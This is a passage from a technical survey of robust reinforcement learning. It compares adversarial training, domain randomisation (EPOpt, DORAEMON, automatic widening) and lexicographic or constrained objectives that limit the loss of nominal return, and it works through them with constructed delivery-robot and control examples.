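WocaR's trade-off depends on the radius and on the weights of these added terms. Suppose a designer maximises nominal return plus $w$ times worst-case return. In example B, the nominally optimal policy remains the best choice until $w$ reaches 1, and the agent then loses 5 points of nominal return. In example C, the agent switches to the safe policy at $w = 1/29$ and loses 1 point. A weight of 0.5 therefore leaves nominal return unchanged in example B but lowers it by 1 point in example C, even though both terms now use the same units.

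### Attempts to limit the loss

One way to protect nominal return is to restrain the adversary. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that RARL can make agents too conservative and training unstable because the adversary's interests are strictly opposed to the agent's. They use a Stackelberg game, in which the agent commits first and its updates take the adversary's response into account. They also add a term to the adversary's objective, so that it is no longer the exact negative of the agent's and steers the adversary towards situations that are "challenging yet solvable". In their tests on robot control and motorway merging, this made training more stable and the agents more robust.

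Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to false observations. Training against the strongest adversary can stall, so they adjust the adversary's strength during training. This method, BARPO, aims to make good policies easier to reach without changing which policy is best. It can recover reward lost because training got stuck, but not reward lost in a task like example B, where nominal and worst-case return conflict.

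Other recent work instead reduces the number of environment steps needed for training. Earlier alternating methods are on-policy, so they need fresh experience from the current policies for each update. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* uses an off-policy method, which can reuse old experience. It exploits the fact that the adversary's return is the negative of the agent's, so one value estimate can serve both. An agent trained in fewer steps may still lose just as much nominal return.

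None of these methods lets the designer directly set the largest acceptable loss of nominal return. The designer can train several policies with different strengths or weights, measure each one's nominal return, and reject those that fall too far. That works if training takes little compute, but the limit then affects only the choice among finished policies, not the training.

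## Training on randomised simulators and noise

Domain randomisation replaces the adversary with chance. The designer gives the simulator adjustable settings, such as friction and mass, chooses a distribution over them, and trains one policy to do well on average. Let $\xi$ stand for the settings, $\phi$ for their distribution, and $J_\xi(\pi)$ for the expected discounted return of $\pi$ in a simulator with settings $\xi$. The objective, as *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) writes it in slightly different notation, is

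$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\phi}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

This formula averages over simulator settings, whereas adversarial training takes the minimum. A setting in which the policy fails is therefore weighted only by its probability under the distribution.

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained the one-legged Hopper this way. One iteration has four steps:

1. The program draws 240 simulators, each with its own torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The mass, for example, comes from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, cut off at 3 and 9.
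2. The current policy controls the robot for one run of up to 1,000 steps in each simulator, without receiving the settings as input.
3. The program uses the rewards to estimate how much better or worse than usual each action turned out.
4. A policy gradient method, in this case TRPO, updates the policy on the pooled runs.

### Randomised dynamics, images and readings

Randomising mass and friction changes the dynamics, and the program usually holds these values fixed for a whole run because a real robot's mass doesn't change from step to step. Randomising images varies colours, lighting or textures but not the physics, so that a policy that works from a camera doesn't depend on how the simulator draws the world. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) cites quadrotor controllers that other researchers trained entirely on synthetic scenes,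 and a robot hand for which OpenAI randomised friction and the object's appearance.

Adding noise to observations changes only the readings. Suppose the program draws each reading from a design kernel, the artificial noise kernel that stands in for the unknown real one. The training objective for a memoryless policy is then the disturbed return under that kernel. In example B, with the sensor wrong one time in five, the agent keeps following its readings and loses no nominal return, whereas worst-case training would reduce that return by 5 points. In example C, the agent always goes slow and loses 1 point.

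The result depends on how well the designer guessed the noise. If the design kernel in example C has an error rate of 1%, the agent still goes fast when it reads $x_1$. It then earns 3 instead of 8 if the real sensor's error rate is 20%.

How long each random draw lasts also matters. If the program holds the friction constant for a whole run, the agent can learn about the floor from how it has moved so far. It can't do this if the program redraws the friction at every step. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) notes that controllers trained with noise redrawn at each step are robust mainly in an average sense, and that this approach doesn't explicitly account for structured uncertainty.

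### One robot, two floors

A constructed example shows how much a policy can gain from memory. A delivery robot makes 100 trips per run, always starting from the same shelf. The floor is dry in half of the simulators and wet in the other half. A fast trip gets a reward of 10 on the dry floor and 0 on the wet floor, where the robot drops the parcel. A slow trip gets 6 on either floor. Rewards are not discounted, and the robot's state at the start of each trip looks the same on both floors.

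A memoryless policy has to treat the two floors alike. It does best by always going slow, which earns 6 per trip, while always going fast averages 5. A policy with memory can go fast on the first trip and, if it drops the parcel, go slow for the other 99.

| Policy | Dry floor | Wet floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the dry floor only | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Randomised training, no memory | 600 | 600 | 600 |
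| Randomised training, with memory | 1,000 | 594 | 797 |
| Knows the floor in advance | 1,000 | 600 | 800 |

If the dry floor is the nominal task, randomisation can lower the memoryless robot's nominal return by 400 points, but it doesn't lower the return of the robot with memory. The loss appears once more than 40% of the training floors are wet, because the memoryless robot then switches to slow trips. For the robot with memory, testing the floor risks 6 points to gain 400, so testing raises its expected return until about 98.5% of the training floors are wet.

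Memory helps here because the robot loses little by testing the fast speed on its first trip. If one dropped parcel broke the robot and ended the run, going fast on the first trip would average 500, so the robot with memory would also go slow.

Engineers give a policy memory by using a recurrent network or by feeding it a window of recent states and actions. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) uses a window and also gives the critic the true simulator settings. The robot doesn't need the critic after training, so these settings need not be available in the real world.

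### What a wider distribution costs

A wider distribution of simulators is more likely to include the real robot, but a policy without memory must make a worse compromise between them. Suppose a robot's distance $z$ from the centre of a path becomes $(c-k)z$ at each step, where the simulator sets the drift $c$ and the agent sets the strength $k$ of its correction. If the robot starts at $z=1$ and the penalty at each step is $z^2$, the total penalty is $1/(1-(c-k)^2)$ when $|c-k|<1$.

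An agent trained for one known drift sets $k=c$ and has a cost of 1. If training uses two equally likely drifts, the best fixed correction is halfway between them. The cost is 1.33 if the drifts are 1 apart and about 10.3 if they are 1.9 apart. Once they are 2 apart, no fixed correction brings the robot back to the centre in both simulators. A policy with memory could avoid most of this cost, because it can work out $c$ from the first step.

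Very wide distributions can also stop the agent from learning at all. Tiboni and colleagues trained ten policies to push a box with a robot arm, using the full range of settings from the start, and none learned anything useful.

More moderate widths give mixed results. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared training without randomisation to training with four increasingly wide ranges. When the test conditions were centred on the nominal ones, a narrow range often beat no randomisation, and widening it further could reduce the gain. When the test conditions lay away from the nominal ones, the two widest ranges did not consistently beat narrower ones, although they overlapped with the test conditions. In the finger-spin task, the narrow range did well even though the test conditions were outside it. The best width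 depended on both the task and the learning algorithm, so a designer can't determine it just from how uncertain the friction or mass is.

### EPOpt: training on the worst simulators

A policy can have a high average return and still fail badly in some runs. Rajeswaran and colleagues' method, EPOpt, therefore adds one step to the iteration described above. After the 240 runs, it keeps only those with the lowest returns and updates the policy on them. If it keeps the worst tenth, the update uses 24 runs.

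This approximately maximises the conditional value at risk, which here means the average return over the worst fraction $f$ of simulators. Setting $f=1$ gives ordinary domain randomisation, and lowering $f$ moves the objective towards the worst case. The objective is approximate because the program tries each simulator once, so a run in an easy simulator may fall in the worst fraction $f$ through bad luck.

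Rajeswaran and colleagues tested Hopper policies on a grid of simulator settings:

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with the mean settings | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All sampled simulators ($f=1$) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst tenth ($f=0.1$) | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst twentieth ($f=0.05$) | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Most of the gain in mean return came from randomisation itself. Concentrating training on the worst tenth then lowered the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Concentrating on the worst twentieth instead lowered both the mean and the 10th percentile, and hardly changed the 5th percentile. These scores average over many simulators, so they don't show how much nominal return is lost. In a separate test that varied only the torso mass, Rajeswaran and colleagues saw almost no loss at any mass.

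The loss can be much larger in other tasks. If half the delivery robot's floors are wet and $f=0.5$, only the return on wet floors counts. The robot then goes slow on every trip, which raises its return by 6 points on wet floors and lowers it by 400 on dry ones.

Small values of $f$ also made early training unstable, because the agent learned only from its poor runs and saw few good ones to imitate. In the grid test, Rajeswaran and colleagues used all the runs for the first 100 iterations and the chosen fraction for the next 100.

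They also trained a policy with the torso mass fixed at 6 and the other three settings randomised. It still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when training varied the mass too. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models that use software tools. Training on other kinds of fault, but not runtime errors, removed about 27% of the performance drop that runtime errors caused.

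EPOpt can use data from the real robot to shift its distribution of simulator settings towards those that explain the robot's behaviour. In a test where another simulator stood in for the real robot, with settings far from the initial distribution, EPOpt found a good policy with 11 runs on that simulator. Rajeswaran and colleagues say that TRPO needs more than 20,000 runs when it learns from scratch.

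### Widening the distribution as the policy improves

A program can begin with easy conditions and widen their range as the agent learns, so that researchers do not have to guess the right width. OpenAI's automatic domain randomisation starts with a range that covers little more than a single simulator. It tests the policy at the edges of the current range and moves an edge outwards if the policy performs well enough there.

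Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used domain randomisation to train a control policy and a vision system entirely in simulation. A real five-fingered hand then solved the cube using both. They also found that policies with memory adapted to their surroundings during a run even though their parameters stayed fixed, which they describe as a sign of emergent meta-learning.

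Testing the edges takes a lot of data. Tiboni and colleagues report that OpenAI's original implementation spent half its training time on these tests, and that each test gives information about at most one setting. Their own method, DORAEMON, adjusts all the settings together. It searches for the distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of spread, under which the policy still succeeds at a required rate. The designer defines success, for example as a minimum return or a maximum distance from a target.

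DORAEMON alternates between training the policy on runs from the current distribution of simulator settings and widening that distribution. Each time, it widens the distribution as far as the required success rate allows, within a limit on how far the distribution may move at once. It predicts the success rate under a wider distribution by reweighting the runs it already has, so a run counts twice as much if the new distribution would make its settings twice as likely. If success falls below the required rate, DORAEMON looks for a nearby distribution with a higher success rate, which can mean narrowing the range again.

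Some simulator settings are impossible for any policy. Tiboni and colleagues illustrate this with a motorised cart that must stay still on a slope. If the motor's maximum force is half the cart's weight, no policy can hold the cart on a slope steeper than 30 degrees. They tried several required success rates and found that lower rates let the training distribution spread further into the impossible slopes, but every resulting policy handled the full range of possible ones.

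DORAEMON's main test with a real robot was to push a box with an unknown centre of mass to within 3 cm of a target. Training randomised 17 settings, and DORAEMON had to keep a success rate of 50%. The simulated results come from 10,000 pushes over the full range of settings, and the real ones from 30 pushes per method. LSDR, an earlier method, adjusts the training distribution to improve the average return over a fixed reference range.

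| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 15.06% | 13.33% |
| Full range from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| LSDR | 37.77% | 46.67% |
| Automatic domain randomisation | 30.45% | 26.67% |
| DORAEMON | 66.57% | 60% |

On the real robot, DORAEMON succeeded 18 times, LSDR 14 times and automatic domain randomisation 8 times. The difference between DORAEMON and LSDR could easily be due to chance. The methods differed more clearly in simulation, where DORAEMON also outperformed automatic domain randomisation on all six benchmark tasks. Tiboni and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so these results don't measure how well OpenAI's much larger system worked.

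DORAEMON almost lets the designer set a minimum reward. On Hopper, Tiboni and colleagues defined success as a return of at least 1,400, 1,600 or 1,800. The method trained on a wider range of dynamics by letting the median return fall towards the chosen threshold. But only half of the runs across all the sampled simulators have to reach the threshold, so a policy could meet this requirement and still do badly in the nominal simulator.

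### Which convergence guarantees survive

Runs pooled from many randomised simulators give a valid estimate of the policy gradient for the average return across those simulators. The probability of a run now includes the probability of drawing its settings, $\phi(\xi)$, but this factor doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so its derivative with respect to them is zero, like those of the transition probabilities.

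EPOpt needs a baseline to keep its gradient unbiased, because changing the policy also changes which runs are the worst. In ordinary policy gradient training, a baseline only reduces variance. When Rajeswaran and colleagues left the baseline out of EPOpt in a test, performance dropped quickly. Automatic widening changes the objective each time it widens the simulator distribution, so a theorem about one fixed objective doesn't cover the whole of training.

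A valid gradient can still lead to a poor policy. An agent that doesn't know the simulator's settings faces a partially observed problem, because the best action in the same state can differ between simulators. Randomised training can also get stuck in the two-model example that Kitamura and colleagues built for worst-case training. If each run uses one of the two models with equal probability, every small shift from $u_2$ towards the much lower-cost $u_1$ raises both the average and the worst-case cost, so a memoryless policy that starts at "always $u_2$" stays there.

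The trap disappears if the program redraws the model at every step. The agent then faces one ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities are the averages of the two models', and the tabular guarantees apply. But this task no longer represents a robot with one fixed, unknown mass.

Memory also turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP if the whole history counts as the state, but the state space is then enormous. With two possible states and two actions at each step, there are more than a million possible histories after ten steps. A bound that requires runs to start in every one of them has little practical use.

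Theorists have proved stronger results for linear-quadratic systems. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* uses an approximate form of gradient domination to prove that policy gradient converges to the global optimum if the sampled systems are similar enough. In the drift example above, for instance, every fixed correction has an infinite average cost if the drifts are too far apart. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that keeps the controlled systems stable and lowers the average cost at every iteration. The paper proves convergence to stationary points in general, but proves convergence to a global optimum, with a rate, only under a gradient domination condition.

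### How far the policy can fall short in the real world

The best policy for the randomised simulators may not be the best one for the real robot. Chen and colleagues study the sim-to-real gap, which they define as the best policy's return on the real system minus the trained policy's return on that system. Robustness regret instead compares one policy's returns in two environments. The memoryless delivery robot has zero robustness regret between the two floors, but its sim-to-real gap on a dry floor is 400.

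In their argument, there are $M$ equally likely simulators, one of which matches the real system, and some policy falls short of the best by at most $C$ in each. The best policy under domain randomisation has the highest average return, so its average shortfall is also at most $C$. No shortfall can be negative, so its shortfall in any single simulator is at most $MC$. For the delivery robot, testing the floor on the first trip falls short by at most 6, which gives a bound of $2 \times 6 = 12$. The actual shortfall is 6 on the wet floor and 0 on the dry one.

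The rest of the proof looks for a policy with a small $C$. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in the outcome of at least one action in some state, an agent can visit those states, work out which simulator it is in, and then act optimally. The gap then grows only with a power of the logarithm of the run's length $H$. If some simulators are nearly identical, the agent may never tell them apart, but the gap still grows no faster than about $\sqrt{H}$. Making the run four times as long then roughly doubles the gap at most, so the loss per step roughly halves. Chen and colleagues also show that no policy can do better than order $\sqrt{H}$ on every such set of simulators.

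These results require an agent that has memory and can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time, so that no early mistake is permanent. Without the second condition, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$. For example, the delivery robot that breaks when it drops a parcel plays safe and loses 4 points on every dry trip, however long the run.

When the settings are continuous, the bound is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real system. Doubling the range of one setting roughly halves that probability. Doubling all 17 ranges in the box-pushing task would divide that probability by about 131,000, so the bound would soon be useless. The actual loss may grow much more slowly.

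Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the best policy and that the real system is among the simulators. Their theory therefore doesn't explain failures such as the ten box-pushing policies that learned nothing from the full range.

### Comparisons with adversarial training

Linear-quadratic control allows a fairly clean comparison between averaging over possible systems and designing for the worst case. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies how to design a controller for an unknown system estimated from data. With a suitable sampling distribution, the extra cost of a controller designed by domain randomisation shrinks at the best possible rate as the data grow. Worst-case design can be too conservative, but it does better when data are scarce because it can stabilise the system even with rough estimates.

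The evidence for neural networks is harder to interpret. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the theorists above) tested robust methods on a common set of disturbances. Domain randomisation with SAC, an off-policy actor-critic method, did best under changed dynamics and delayed actions. ATLA-SA-PPO, which combines a learned adversary with SA-PPO's penalty, did best under disturbed observations and actions.

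These results only partly match what each method trained on. The randomised agent met no delays in training, and ATLA-SA-PPO's adversary disturbed only observations. *RobustRLlib* concludes that the disturbance a method is designed for doesn't reliably predict where it will do best. The randomised agent also trained for 1 million steps, while ATLA-SA-PPO trained for about 5 million and had a recurrent policy with memory. The ranking therefore can't isolate the effect of replacing an average with an adversary.

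The randomisation was also narrow. On the three locomotion tasks, training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by at most 10%, while the main tests changed them by up to 40%. Across all the robust methods in those tests, the lead over standard training fell from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the strongest, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

*RobustRLlib* also tested the methods, all using PPO as the base algorithm, on a robot arm that had to open a drawer without straining its joints beyond a set limit. Under conditions outside the training ranges, plain domain randomisation had the same 99.6% success rate as SPiDR, which combines randomised training with a penalty for uncertain safety. SPiDR stayed within the joint limit in 84% of its runs, but domain randomisation exceeded it in every run because its objective did not include joint strain.

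## Ranking reward above robustness

A designer who strengthens an adversary or widens a simulator's range learns only after training how much nominal return this costs. The alternative is to fix the largest acceptable loss first. Let $K(\pi)$ be any measure of robustness, $J_{\text{best}}$ the highest nominal return that training has achieved, and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. The problem is then

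$$\max_\pi K(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{best}} - \varepsilon$$

Ranking reward above robustness gives a lexicographic objective with two levels. The first is nominal return, and the policies whose returns are within the tolerance of the best form the near-optimal set. The second is robustness, which is used only to choose between policies in that set.

### What a fixed weight leaves open

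A penalty method instead maximises $J(\pi) + wK(\pi)$ for a fixed weight $w$. Suppose $K$ is the disturbed return and a designer can choose among three policies in each of two tasks:

| Policy | Task 1, nominal | Task 1, disturbed | Task 2, nominal | Task 2, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Cautious | 98 | 60 | 95 | 48 |
| Very cautious | 90 | 72 | 60 | 85 |

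With $w = 1$, the very cautious policy has the highest total in both tasks, though it gives up 10 points of nominal return in task 1 and 40 in task 2. The return lost is at most $w$ times the robustness gained, so the designer can't use $w$ to limit the loss to a chosen amount without knowing beforehand how much robustness can be gained in the task.

A tolerance of 5 selects the cautious policy in both tasks, with a loss of 2 points of nominal return in task 1 and 5 in task 2. The loss stays within the tolerance whatever the frontier's shape, provided that the final policy satisfies the constraint. However, the tolerance can also rule out a favourable trade-off. In task 2, giving up another 35 points of nominal return would have raised the disturbed return by 37.

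The guarantee is relative to the best return *achieved*. If training stalls at 92 when 100 was possible, a tolerance of 5 allows a policy that earns 87.

### Lexicographic policy gradients

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a policy gradient method for any number of ranked objectives. Their own tests put safety first and reward second. For robust training, nominal return takes first place and robustness second, and the method has three parts:

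1. **Estimating the best return.** While nominal return is still improving, the program keeps overwriting an estimate $\hat{k}$ with the current return. Once the return has converged, $\hat{k}$ stays fixed.
2. **Improving the policy.** The program follows the gradient of the Lagrangian, $K(\pi) + \lambda\,(J(\pi) - \hat{k} + \varepsilon)$, which combines the robustness objective with the constraint. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the current weight on nominal return.
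3. **Adjusting the multiplier.** The program replaces $\lambda$ with $\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{k} - \varepsilon - J(\pi))\big)$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate. The multiplier rises when the return is below the threshold and falls when it is above.

A constructed example shows how the multiplier works. Let $c$ measure how cautious a robot is, from 0 to 10. Its nominal return is $100 - c^2$ and its robustness score is $10c$. The first stage finds $c = 0$ and sets $\hat{k} = 100$. With a tolerance of 4, the threshold is 96 and the right answer is $c = 2$. For a given multiplier, the Lagrangian is highest at $c = 5/\lambda$, or at 10 if that is lower. The table starts at $\lambda = 1$, uses $\eta = 0.05$, and lets the policy converge before each multiplier update.

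| Multiplier | Caution | Nominal return | Shortfall | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.00 | 75.0 | 21.0 | 2.05 |
| 2.05 | 2.44 | 94.1 | 1.9 | 2.15 |
| 2.15 | 2.33 | 94.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| 2.22 | 2.25 | 94.9 | 1.1 | 2.27 |

The multiplier approaches 2.5, where $c = 2$. If it had started at 4, the return would have been 98.4, and the multiplier would have dropped to 3.88. This is therefore a penalty method with an automatically adjusted weight. It meets the tolerance only once it has converged, so stopping after the fourth row would produce a policy that gives up 5.1 points instead of 4.

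### Learning at separate speeds

Solving the two levels one after the other can take a lot of data, so Skalse and colleagues update everything at once, at different speeds. Each policy update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + (\beta_1 + \lambda\beta_2)\,\nabla J + \beta_2\,\nabla K$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the learning rates for nominal return and robustness. As training goes on, $\beta_2$ must become negligible compared with $\beta_1$. The multiplier's rate after the first objective converges lies between them, and the critic learns faster than all three. A slowly changing quantity then sees the faster ones as already settled.

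This separation appears slowly. The convergence proof requires each rate to have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, so rates that shrink as a power of the step number $t$ must lie between $t^{-0.5}$ and $t^{-1}$. With two objectives, the method needs a chain of five such rates. If they start equal and their exponents are evenly spaced, neighbouring rates differ by less than a factor of six after a million updates. In practice, a designer has to separate them by choosing different starting values.

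The combined update also tends to leave most of the tolerance unused. If $\beta_1$ is ten times $\beta_2$, nominal return in the caution example has an effective weight of $10 + \lambda$. The multiplier falls to zero and the policy settles at $c = 0.5$ with a return of 99.75, so it gives up only 0.25 of the four points allowed. This does not harm the original aim, because Skalse and colleagues shrink the tolerance to zero during training and use it mainly as a mathematical aid. A designer who wants to trade all four points for robustness would have to switch off the $\beta_1$ term once $\hat{k}$ is known.

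### What the convergence theorem covers

Skalse and colleagues prove that if A2C or PPO reaches a local or global optimum with one objective, up to some margin, the lexicographic version built on it reaches a local or global lexicographic optimum up to corresponding margins. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, a policy that is twice continuously differentiable in its parameters, critics that converge when the policy is held fixed, and the same form of objective at every level.

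The margins in this theorem depend on how well the policy and critic networks can represent the solution. They are different from the designer's tolerance, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network will lose at most four points.

The result for A2C is local and requires finitely many states and actions, a linear critic, and a policy that can always get from any state to any other. The walkway robot doesn't meet the last condition because it can't leave the fallen state. The result for PPO is global, but it applies to a version that uses two-layer networks and a KL penalty instead of clipping. If the penalty is strong enough, the margins vanish as the networks become infinitely wide.

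The same work has a stronger result for Q-learning with finitely many states and actions. The agent discards every action whose Q-value is more than $\tau$ below the best, then picks the most robust of the rest. In the limit, it loses at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ of the first objective, so the designer can set the maximum loss in advance. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a designer willing to lose 5 points would set $\tau = 0.05$. This bound doesn't carry over to a robot with continuous controls.

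Skalse and colleagues compared lexicographic A2C and PPO with constrained methods on three tasks, ranking safety first. On a cart-and-pole task, the lexicographic algorithms were safe but earned less reward than several others. In a grid with unsafe squares, they earned the most reward at a similar level of safety. In dense traffic at an intersection, every algorithm crashed about as often as a random driver, but the lexicographic ones still improved their second objective. Skalse and colleagues regard this as failing gracefully. If nominal return were ranked first, the same behaviour would mean making a policy robust even though its return was poor.

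### Constraining reward to save effort or find alternatives

*Value Constrained Model-Free Continuous Control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) also treats reward as a constraint. Policies trained only for reward often jerk a robot's motors between extremes, which wears them out. The paper's method minimises control effort while requiring a set level of reward, and learns the constraint's Lagrange multiplier during training. The designer specifies the required reward as a number, whereas a lexicographic method first measures the best return and then subtracts a tolerance. Smoother control may help a robot cope with changes, but the objective doesn't include disturbances.

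Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution Is Not All You Need*, instead use structured maximum-entropy training to learn several near-optimal policies at once, with one network that receives a policy label as an extra input. The agent earns a bonus for visiting states that reveal which label it has, but only when its return is close to the best. After the environment changes, it tries the policies in turn and keeps the one that works best. If two routes across a warehouse are almost equally fast and a fallen shelf blocks one, the robot can switch to the other.

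The designer doesn't need to model the disturbance, but the robot needs trial runs after the change, and a failed trial may be expensive. Diversity also doesn't help if every near-optimal policy has the same weakness.

### Projecting gradients instead of weighting them

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids multipliers, which need tuning. It computes a gradient for each objective and removes from the lower-ranked gradient any component that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If the gradient for nominal return is $(1, 0)$ and the gradient for robustness is $(-1, 1)$, the update follows $(0, 1)$. To a first approximation, this raises robustness and leaves nominal return unchanged.

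The approximation is weakest at a nominal optimum, where it matters most, because the gradient of the return is zero there and doesn't rule out any direction. The first step towards robustness can then lose return, which later steps have to recover. The tolerance, which is zero by default, applies to each update, so it doesn't limit the total loss.

The method's convergence theorem has a related problem, because it caps the step size at a multiple of the overlap between the update and each objective's gradient. In the example above, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ have no overlap, so the cap is zero. The cap is zero whenever the projection has removed a conflict.

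Always optimising the lowest-ranked objective can leave the agent without enough experience of the others, so LPPG-RL picks an objective at random before each update and optimises it subject only to those ranked above it. Qiu and colleagues compared LPPG-RL with lexicographic PPO and with the projection method from Tercan and Prabhu's *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The projection method needs a threshold for each objective. In the test, the agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order of priority. The table gives average scores over ten training runs of a million steps. An obstacle score of 0 means no collisions.

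| Method | One goal: obstacle | One goal: goal | Two goals: obstacle | Two goals: first | Two goals: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic PPO | −20 | 740 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| Tercan and Prabhu | −19 | 714 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| LPPG-RL with PPO | 0 | 427 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Lexicographic PPO earned the most on the first goal by driving through the obstacle, even though avoiding it ranked higher. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the method's sensitivity to the multiplier's settings. With two goals, Tercan and Prabhu's method scored at least as well as LPPG-RL on all three higher-ranked objectives, so it wins a strict lexicographic comparison of the averages, but LPPG-RL completed more goals. The gap between the two methods on the first goal is smaller than the spread between runs.

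On a simulated humanoid, Qiu and colleagues ranked staying upright first, moving forward second and saving effort third. LPPG-RL moved forward much better than ordinary PPO, scoring 108 against 62, and used less effort. Although staying upright ranked first, LPPG-RL scored lower on it than PPO, 543 against 571. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because it spent only part of its training on that objective. Neither test compares the methods' robustness. When Qiu and colleagues added noise to the agent's state in the one-goal task, LPPG-RL still avoided the obstacle, but they didn't run the other methods under that noise.

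### When the right multiplier exists

The Lagrangian step replaces a constrained problem with a weighted one, which may have a different solution. For any multiplier, the maximum of the Lagrangian is an upper bound on the best robustness in the near-optimal set. The dual value is the lowest of these bounds across all multipliers, and the duality gap is the difference between the dual value and the true optimum.

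*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero if all objectives are expected discounted rewards in the same MDP, the rewards are bounded, and some policy strictly satisfies the constraints. A positive tolerance guarantees the last condition here, because the policy that achieved the best return lies above the threshold.

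The proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Returns are linear in these visit frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies belongs to some third policy. If one policy has a nominal return of 100 and a robustness score of 20, and another has 90 and 40, some policy has 95 and 30. The frontier therefore never curves inward, so every policy on it maximises some weighted sum of the two scores. The result nearly holds for neural networks that can approximate every policy closely, although small errors in the policy can grow by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the visit frequencies.

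The best multiplier may fail to identify a single policy, although *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that this theorem makes constrained learning seem no harder than ordinary learning once that multiplier is known. In example C, an agent that goes fast on a fraction $p$ of its $x_1$ readings and never on its $x_2$ readings earns $8 + p$ nominally and $8 - 5p$ under noise. With a tolerance of 0.5, the best choice is $p = 0.5$. The Lagrangian changes with $p$ at the rate $\lambda - 5$, so the agent always goes slow if $\lambda$ is below 5, always goes fast on $x_1$ readings if it is above 5, and is indifferent at exactly 5. With a learning rate of 0.4, the multiplier can alternate between 4.9 and 5.1 for ever, and the policy's nominal return then alternates between 8, which breaks the constraint, and 9.

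Averaging the policies' visit frequencies solves this. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) reports a test with a single transition model in which this average came close to the optimum, while averaging the action probabilities did not. In example C the two averages are the same, because actions don't affect which state comes next.

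### When the disturbance changes the dynamics

The theorem fails if nominal return and robustness come from different transition models. Suppose a delivery robot chooses at every step between going fast and going slow, and can't tell what kind of floor it is on. On the dry training floor, a fast step earns 2 and a slow step earns 1. On a wet floor, a slow step earns 1, and a fast step earns nothing and breaks the robot. If it goes slow with probability $p$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, its returns are

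- nominal: $200 - 100p$
- disturbed: $p/(1 - 0.99p)$

With a tolerance of 10, $p$ can be at most 0.1, which gives a disturbed return of about 0.11. The disturbed return is convex in $p$, so the Lagrangian is highest at one of the two extremes of $p$. The robot always goes slow if the multiplier is below 1 and always goes fast if it is above 1. The dual value is 10, about ninety times the highest return that a permitted memoryless policy can get on the wet floor.

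The robot could earn that 10 by choosing at random, once at the start of each run, whether to go slow throughout, with probability 0.1 of doing so. On the dry floor it would average 190. But it would have to remember its choice, which a network that chooses afresh at every step can't do. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives another example with a gap, in which both the objective and the constraint are worst cases. The gap disappears when the uncertain transition probability is known exactly.

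### Conflicting gradients and the epigraph form

Even with the right multiplier, gradient training may not find the policy that maximises the Lagrangian. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues construct robust constrained tasks with two transition models in which the gradients of the objective and the constraint cancel at a poor policy. A small adjustment makes that policy a strict local optimum. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its Lagrangian is at least 18 points worse than the best, with returns ranging from 0 to 100.

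The same problem can arise when the constraint is on nominal return. In the later two-model example by Kitamura and colleagues, model 1 can serve as the training task and model 2 as the disturbed one. For any multiplier between about 0.006 and 180, every small change from the policy "always $u_2$" then raises the weighted cost, even though "always $u_1$" is much better.

Ranking the objectives avoids this trap in this example. Starting from "always $u_2$", training on model 1 alone leads to a policy that plays $u_1$ in $x_1$ and $u_2$ in $x_2$. This policy has the lowest possible nominal cost, but its cost in model 2 is about 3.2. Switching to $u_1$ in $x_2$ then leaves the cost in model 1 unchanged and steadily lowers the cost in model 2 to 0.1. There is no proof that this will work on other problems. If the tolerance is so large that the constraint has no effect, the problem becomes ordinary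 worst-case training, which is NP-hard for a general list of transition models.

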